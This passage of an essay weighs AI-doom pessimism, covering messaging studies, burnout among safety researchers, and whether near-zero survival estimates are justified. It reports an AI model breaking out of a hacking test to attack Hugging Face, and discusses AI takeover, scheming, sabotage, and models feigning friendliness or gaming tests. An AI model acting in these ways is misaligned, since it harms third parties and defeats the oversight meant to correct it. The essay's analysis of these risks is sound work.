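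The post had the opposite effect on others. One reader said it helped convince them that nobody knew what to do and that they should therefore try to solve alignment themselves. Another decided to "somewhat radically re-orient" their life. A third, who had a highly paid job, found the thought of dying soon more motivating than the job.

These are statements of intention. The first reader planned only to think about alignment for four days to see whether they could make progress, and expected it to remain a hobby because they knew of no suitable organisations in Europe. People who felt crushed may have been less likely to comment, so counting the replies wouldn't show which reaction was more common.

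Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought AI_WAIFU's attitude helps people stay motivated but risks making them lose sight of reality, and that Yudkowsky's has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He advised people to try different framings and keep whichever worked for them. He wouldn't recommend "death with dignity" to everyone, because he expected people's minds to work very differently.

Yudkowsky later came close to agreeing. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he says he copes through a great distaste for drama and by remembering that the end of the world is not about him. He doubts this will help anyone else. This way of coping also differs rather a lot from trying to collect a hundred personal dignity points.

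Bensinger's advice is sensible for choosing a framing, but readers can't discard the underlying estimate as easily. Someone who learns from the post that a respected researcher expects everyone to die can reject the word "dignity" and still be frightened. Much of the distress may therefore come from the estimate itself, in which case Ladish's name for the strategy would help only a little. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving people the same estimate with different framings.

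### What doom messages do to the public

The largest relevant experiment is about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11 used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

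The doom messages increased people's stated willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. They had much less effect on beliefs, since none of the 11 interventions raised belief in climate change by more than 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Among people who were already sceptical or unsure about climate change, the doom messages reduced support for climate policies.

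The researchers also measured effort. Participants could search through numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they completed, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and several, including the doom messages, appeared to reduce it.

One possible reason is that participants felt helpless, because planting a few trees can seem pointless beside a catastrophe. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, and they couldn't say how much each explanation contributed. If time was the main reason, we can't infer much from the result about whether doom discourages people.

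Studies of messages about AI have mostly measured opinions. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful article increased support for regulation most, partly because it made readers think that regulation would work. Both articles made people more willing to look for information and discuss the subject.

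*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Talk of catastrophe may work better later in a message. In July and August 2026 the polling firm Engagious had groups of conservatives and liberals turn dials to show their reactions to messages. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with current harms such as lost jobs, then describing recent incidents with AI systems, and only then future catastrophes.

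Believing that things could go well also seems to matter. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) analyses a climate experiment with 1,654 people. Those who thought a good future more likely supported climate policy more, and so did those who thought a bad future more likely, though the link was somewhat stronger for the good future. The letters made the good future seem less likely, which may have worked against them. The analysis was exploratory and correlational, so it can't establish that hope caused the support.

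These experiments are a reason to doubt confident claims about what motivates people, including Yudkowsky's and Ladish's. When other researchers asked academics to predict how the 11 climate interventions would affect tree planting, their predictions were no more accurate than a simple rule such as "nothing will have any effect". *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* also reports that telling people their carbon footprint, a method that major environmental agencies promote, failed to change behaviour.

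### Why specialists may react differently

Specialists have already heard the case that AI is dangerous. Soares and a Harvard physicist surveyed the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who had known little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read texts about AI safety and mostly liked them, but their opinions changed so little that the researchers couldn't be sure the texts had any effect.

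Both surveys measured opinions, but experts could lose heart without changing their opinions. The climate experiment measured effort, but only a few minutes of it, from people with no particular connection to the problem. An alignment researcher has chosen the work, gets paid for it and has colleagues who expect results, which should make a gloomy message less discouraging. But the researcher may hear such messages every day for years.

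### How alignment researchers are coping

Surveys of people who already do this kind of work are therefore more useful, although they can't isolate the effect of a framing. 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to work on major global problems, published one in July 2026. Spencer Greenberg's team had surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, and each question got between 60 and 110 answers. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

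| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 52% said such problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who were struggling may have been more likely to answer, and some respondents worked on causes unrelated to AI.

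The most common complaints in alignment work are familiar from other demanding jobs. If belief in doom were the main cause of the strain, hopelessness and fear of death would probably rank higher. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people starting out in alignment also move between fellowships that last only a few months, which would be stressful in any field.

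High stakes can make ordinary burnout worse. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes burnout among people on a summer residency in the San Francisco Bay Area. A programme manager there suggested that people burn out even without working the longest hours because they find it hard to justify stopping. One resident had planned a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Colleagues had talked about AI safety at lunch, housemates had worked on AI, and evening events had covered the same subjects.

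People can feel this kind of pressure without a near-zero estimate. Yudkowsky's history suggests that someone who gives humanity an even chance has more reason to feel that every hour counts than someone who gives it 0.1%. Extreme pessimists may even feel free to rest, though they risk losing interest. Overwork is a greater risk for their more hopeful colleagues.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, summarises his view that fear is useful for short bursts of drastic action but not for years of work. Some respondents said starting on something concrete had reduced their anxiety. For people who still expect the worst, Greenberg recommends the attitude of a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Ladish had also pictured a terminal patient, but one who was peaceful and no longer fighting. The same image can evidently encourage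 one person and discourage another, which supports Bensinger's advice.

### What quitting costs a long shot

People who lose hope or exhaust themselves may leave early, which harms long shots more than incremental work. Suppose the two projects in the running example each take one person ten years. The incremental project delivers a tenth of its benefit each year, and that benefit remains if the person leaves. The long shot is worthless unless the person finishes it. The table gives the expected gain in humanity's chance of survival, in percentage points.

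| Chance of quitting each year | Chance of lasting ten years | Gain from the long shot | Gain from incremental work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.059 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.032 | 0.036 |

When the annual chance of quitting rises from 10% to 20%, incremental work loses about two fifths of its value and the long shot loses more than two thirds. The two are equally valuable when the annual chance of quitting is about 18.5%. A pessimist who prefers long shots because of their variance should also ask how long they could stand to work on one.

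Nobody has measured how much a framing changes the chance of quitting. The comments on Yudkowsky's post record how people felt within days of reading it, and a shock that gets someone to start work might not help them in the sixth year. Field-building programmes don't collect much better evidence. As *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* points out, they can easily count the people who complete a fellowship or find a job, but it is harder to tell who deserves credit for a researcher who is still effective five years later.

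Theorists can also make their projects less dependent on their own endurance by writing up partial results clearly enough for somebody else to continue. The long shot in the table needs ten years of work, but several people could do it in turn.

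## Whether a near-zero estimate can be trusted

The case for long shots depends on the belief that humanity's chance of solving alignment is close to zero. Critics say that nobody has the evidence to justify such a low estimate, and that people who base their decisions on one start to misjudge what they see.

### Why ruin might be the default

Soares, who puts the chance of catastrophe above 90%, believes that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival is a small target. He has found that people misread his estimate. They think he sees catastrophe as the small target, and they wonder how he can be so sure humanity will hit it.

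He lists about fifteen things that have to go right. For example, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without a real AGI to study. The organisation that builds AGI has to keep its technology from leaking, and governments must not get in the way.

Suppose there are twelve such requirements and humanity has a 60% chance of meeting each one. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all twelve is 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. But the requirements are correlated, as Soares concedes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity turns out to be highly competent, in which case it has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement. Each requirement could still have a 60% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all twelve would be 2.8%, thirteen times as high.

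Most of Soares's remaining hope is that he is wrong, either about humanity's competence or about his whole model. He doubts humanity's competence partly because of how the US government handled COVID-19. Christiano is much less pessimistic, but the pandemic lowered his confidence too. In 2019 he had thought it was 50-50 whether humanity would rise to a challenge like this.

### What uncertainty implies

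A common objection to high estimates of doom is that nobody can predict a new technology well enough to be so sure. Defenders of those estimates answer that uncertainty is reassuring only when success is the default. A new bridge will probably stand even if an observer doesn't know the details, because people have built many bridges. But a new kind of rocket will probably fail if its engineers are unsure of the details, and so will a computer system under attack by a skilled opponent. Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, agrees in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* that unknowns reduce the chance of hitting a narrow target.

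Comparing alignment to a first rocket launch is a good answer to someone who treats ignorance as a reason for optimism. But the two sides disagree about whether alignment resembles a first launch, so the comparison can't settle their dispute. It also doesn't justify extreme confidence in failure. Even if nine out of ten first launches fail, that suggests a 10% chance of success, a hundred times the pessimist's 0.1%.

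One commenter on Soares's argument gave two cases where extreme confidence is reasonable. Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine, because the laws of physics rule out every design. A person's next flight almost certainly won't crash, because millions of flights land safely every year. No known law rules out success at alignment, and researchers don't have a long record of failing to align superintelligence.

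### Christiano's disagreements

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that AI systems might deliberately and irreversibly take power from humanity, and that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment. He objected mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence.

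Christiano thought Yudkowsky judged how hard alignment is largely from his own experience working on it. But few people had tried, and Christiano doubted that MIRI could have solved most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) was therefore weak evidence that nobody could.

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be solvable or hopeless, and a small institute would have a 5% chance of solving it if it is solvable. If the institute fails, the chance that the problem is solvable drops only from 50% to 49%. If instead a large field with an 80% chance of solving it fails, the chance drops to 17%. Years of fruitless work can justify a lot of pessimism, but only if the people doing the work would probably have succeeded on a solvable problem.

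Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that people must get alignment right the first time a system is able to take over. Yudkowsky has since illustrated this with the Viking 1 Mars lander in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. After six years on Mars, the lander's battery was deteriorating, so engineers sent new software to help. The update accidentally overwrote the data that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact.

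Christiano thinks people can learn a great deal from weaker AI systems before they build dangerous ones. The Viking 1 lander partly supports him, since NASA had never landed anything on Mars before and still got six years of use from it. Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from the weaker systems will hold for dangerous ones. NASA at least understood the physics of Mars well enough to know which tests on Earth were relevant.

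Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, but Christiano prefers to compare it to animal breeding, because developers shape AI systems deliberately. He expects that breeding humans to be friendly and accept correction would work across the present range of human ability, though it might well fail far beyond that range. Kosoy replied that people might learn to game the breeders' tests.

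Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to back his intuitions with predictions, and recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected physicists not to find the Higgs boson. Kosoy thought the criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence was fair, but that optimists were often overconfident too.

### How a rival model changes the estimate

A pessimist doesn't have to accept Christiano's view for it to matter. Suppose the pessimist's own model gives humanity a chance *p*, a rival model gives it a chance *q*, and the pessimist thinks there is a probability *w* that the rival is right. The overall chance is

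$$P = (1-w)\,p + w\,q$$

If *p* is 0.1%, *q* is 40% and *w* is 5%, the overall chance of success is 2.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the model that the pessimist gives a 5% chance of being right.

The table shows how this affects the choice of project. The incremental project adds one bit under either model. The long shot again has a 1% chance of raising humanity's prospects to 30%, so it adds nothing if the rival model is right.

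| Weight on the rival model | Overall chance of success | Gain from incremental work (percentage points) | Gain from the long shot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 8.1% | 3.5 | 0.24 |

The incremental project is the better choice when the weight on the rival model exceeds about 1.1%. In this example, preferring long shots therefore requires almost complete confidence that the more hopeful people are wrong.

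Some pessimists, such as Soares, have already allowed for their own mistakes and shouldn't do so again. But someone whose estimate is still 0.1% after this allowance can give the rival model a weight of at most 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

Doubts about the model behind a near-zero estimate can raise the estimate substantially but can barely lower it. Giving 5% weight to a model in which success is impossible would lower a 0.1% estimate only to 0.095%. The same reasoning applies to people who are almost certain that AI is safe. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% but gives 5% weight to a model with a 40% risk should estimate it at about 2%.

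The formula doesn't specify how much weight a rival model deserves. A model doesn't deserve weight just because someone holds it, since inventors of perpetual motion machines have models too. A better reason to take a model seriously is that informed people hold it for reasons the pessimist can't refute, and Christiano's list contains several such reasons. Scott Alexander allows for being wrong in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he leaves a 25% chance that AI able to do most knowledge work arrives after 2045, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

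An estimate also depends on its assumptions. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, but thinks sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent the catastrophe. A person can therefore think technical alignment has a near-zero chance of success and still give humanity a better chance of survival.

### Neglected or nearly impossible

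Soares wrote in 2022 that he was very pessimistic because he thought hardly anyone was working on the central difficulty of alignment, not because he thought alignment was extraordinarily hard. He considered it "normally hard" and expected "death by problem not assailed".

Soares's estimate is easier to change than it looks because it is partly a forecast of what other people will do. Yudkowsky's view is harder to change. In a comment on Kosoy's review, he wrote that guessing a solution would be "impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weaker systems. Recruiting more researchers is a good response if Soares's diagnosis was right, but if Yudkowsky is right, they will mostly fail and stopping AI development is the better response.

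*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an April 2026 essay, guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work. Its author has become less pessimistic because of how language models turned out, but doesn't think the field will finish in time, and wants it to grow more than twice as fast. If 15% is done and the amount of completed work doubles every two years, researchers would finish in about five and a half years. If it doubled every year, they would need less than three. Both estimates assume that different people's work adds up, which is one of the things Soares says has to go right.

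A fairly small risk can also be worth working on if few people are working on it. In AI Impacts' older interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk at around 10% and thought that good preparation might halve it. So few people were working on the problem that he thought one more could contribute a thousandth of that improvement. That person would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving humanity, which he considered a good deal.

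### Pessimism that makes itself true

Critch warns that gloom can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of two companies would slow down if it thought the other was at least 40% likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 50%, both slow down, but if both put it at 10%, neither does. Either belief would be self-fulfilling, so a pessimist who correctly predicted that neither would slow down might still have been wrong to think they couldn't.

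Soares wrote in 2022 that the chance to get the leading developers to cooperate had passed around 2015, although he supported people who wanted to prove him wrong. By autumn 2026, chief executives of AI companies were publicly discussing a possible slowdown. That isn't an agreement to slow down, but anyone who had taken Soares's judgement as final would have missed a chance to help.

The danger also applies to technical research if neglect is a large part of the problem. A theorist who reads that alignment is hopeless might choose another subject, which would leave alignment more neglected. Optimism can cause similar harm, since a company that is sure alignment is easy has no reason to slow down or pay for more research.

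### Agreement that comes from deference

After Christiano published his list, a researcher commented that they had privately written their own when Yudkowsky's came out. It shared eleven points with Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the researcher had kept it private and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. He said people should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions.

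Another reader thought Yudkowsky was partly responsible. This reader believed many people had concluded from his writing that they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution, because he would assume they couldn't think correctly about the problem. If so, his readers agreed less than they appeared to. If eight of ten people copy their estimate from the other two, the group has only two independent estimates.

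*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a short introduction for the public. One writer who shares their pessimism sensibly warns that it's a mistake for a non-expert to finish the book as pessimistic as they are. Their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions, and a reader can't check that experience.

Agreement inside AI companies has a similar weakness. People who expect AI to kill everyone are less likely to join such a company or rise to the top of it, so its leaders will tend to be optimists whatever the evidence.

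### When every result is bad news

*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* complains that the book doesn't offer a theory that people could test with data. Mechanize is an AI company with a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. If the good behaviour of present models doesn't reassure Soares but their bad behaviour still alarms him, his estimate of doom can only rise.

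The rules of probability don't allow this. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is:

$$P(\text{doom}) = P(E)\,P(\text{doom} \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(\text{doom} \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of doom at 95%, expects an alarming incident this year with 80% probability, and would raise the estimate to 96% if one happened. If the year passes without an incident, the estimate has to fall to 91%. Someone who would stay at 95% after a quiet year can't consistently go up after an incident. The same rule means that optimists who are reassured by every well-behaved model should be worried by a badly behaved one.

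A real incident in 2026 shows how easily people can neglect this. An OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the interviewer suggests that the more careful OpenAI turns out to have been, the more frightening the result is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blames both carelessness and the technology, and is grateful that the failure appeared in an easily preventable form. These views are reasonable, but a person who finds both explanations alarming should also have been somewhat reassured by the months without such an attack.

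### Honesty about hope

Yudkowsky answered the charge of distortion by arguing that pursuing dignity protects people's judgement, since they can do it without overrating their plans. He also thought that if everyone was going to die, he might as well speak plainly. But he discouraged people from wailing in the streets, because the public would then associate this belief with people who can't control their emotions.

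This protects well against wishful thinking but not against excessive gloom. People who take pride in facing bad news may start to treat the worse of two estimates as the more honest one. Honest people can also be badly wrong, so Yudkowsky's sincerity isn't evidence for his estimate.

He also didn't give a number in the 2022 post, and its April 1 date kept confusing readers. More than three years later, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) still described the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. A pessimist who wants to be honest about the odds should give a rough range and say what evidence would change it.

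### The record from 2022 to 2026

Yudkowsky gave few dates or probabilities in 2021 and 2022, so nobody can score his forecasts precisely. In the 2021 chat he expected DeepMind to reach AGI first, with Facebook's researchers perhaps a couple of years behind. By April 2026, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for the best models, while Facebook's parent company, Meta, was struggling to keep up. His mistake about which companies would lead has little bearing on whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

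He was closer on research and institutions. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, compares events with the plan that its author and many others were following in 2024. They hoped to buy time, mainly through companies' promises to stop scaling up if tests showed danger, and then use fairly weak AI systems to help solve the remaining technical and policy problems.

The author had helped propose those promises but no longer expected them to hold. Most companies had adopted weaker versions, and even Anthropic had loosened its own. Progress was fast enough that AI might do nearly all coding by 2028. Ambitious research programmes, including attempts to fully understand how neural networks work, hadn't paid off "in a massive way". The field had also come to depend heavily on Anthropic, and the US administration openly opposed AI safety.

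*Have we already lost?* still answers no. Simple methods of aligning and monitoring models had worked for longer than some people expected, and as of April the author had seen no sign of models coherently pursuing their own goals or deliberately sabotaging the companies' work. Governments had kept their AI safety institutes, and the American public remained suspicious of AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Anthropic had also withheld its new Mythos model from the public because hackers could have used it. In 2022 Yudkowsky had imagined managers who heard a warning and carried on. His case differs because those managers feared the model's own intentions, but Anthropic did hold back a valuable product.

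Language models also understand human values better than many researchers once expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand them. Models then learned a great deal about values from human writing. However, Yudkowsky had predicted that training an AI to appear friendly wouldn't give it friendly motives that lasted once its abilities went far beyond its training. This progress doesn't refute him, because a model can understand what people want without caring about it. One commenter on the April series similarly argued that the lack of scheming so far is consistent with forecasts in which it starts later.

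The attack on Hugging Face came after the series, and by November Christiano was much more worried. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% over the next year. He saw a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers didn't slow down, and thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling it. He hoped AI systems would find a solution during the transition.

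Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He adds that even people who expected fast progress, including himself, underestimated it. He thinks Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

If so, events have matched the expectations of Christiano, who was never close to certain of doom. They are strong evidence against people who dismissed the danger, but weak evidence for deciding between Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. Suppose Yudkowsky's model gave an incident like the Hugging Face attack a 90% chance of happening by now, Christiano's gave it 60%, and a sceptic's gave it 5%. The attack then favours Yudkowsky over the sceptic by 18 to 1, but over Christiano by only 1.5 to 1, or about 0.6 bits of evidence.

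Other informed people have looked at the same events and remain far from either extreme. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, puts the risk at 25%. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner thinks technical alignment is going better than expected. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem "pretty nice". That depends on whether the niceness will last when AI systems are much more capable than people, and nobody has yet observed such a system.
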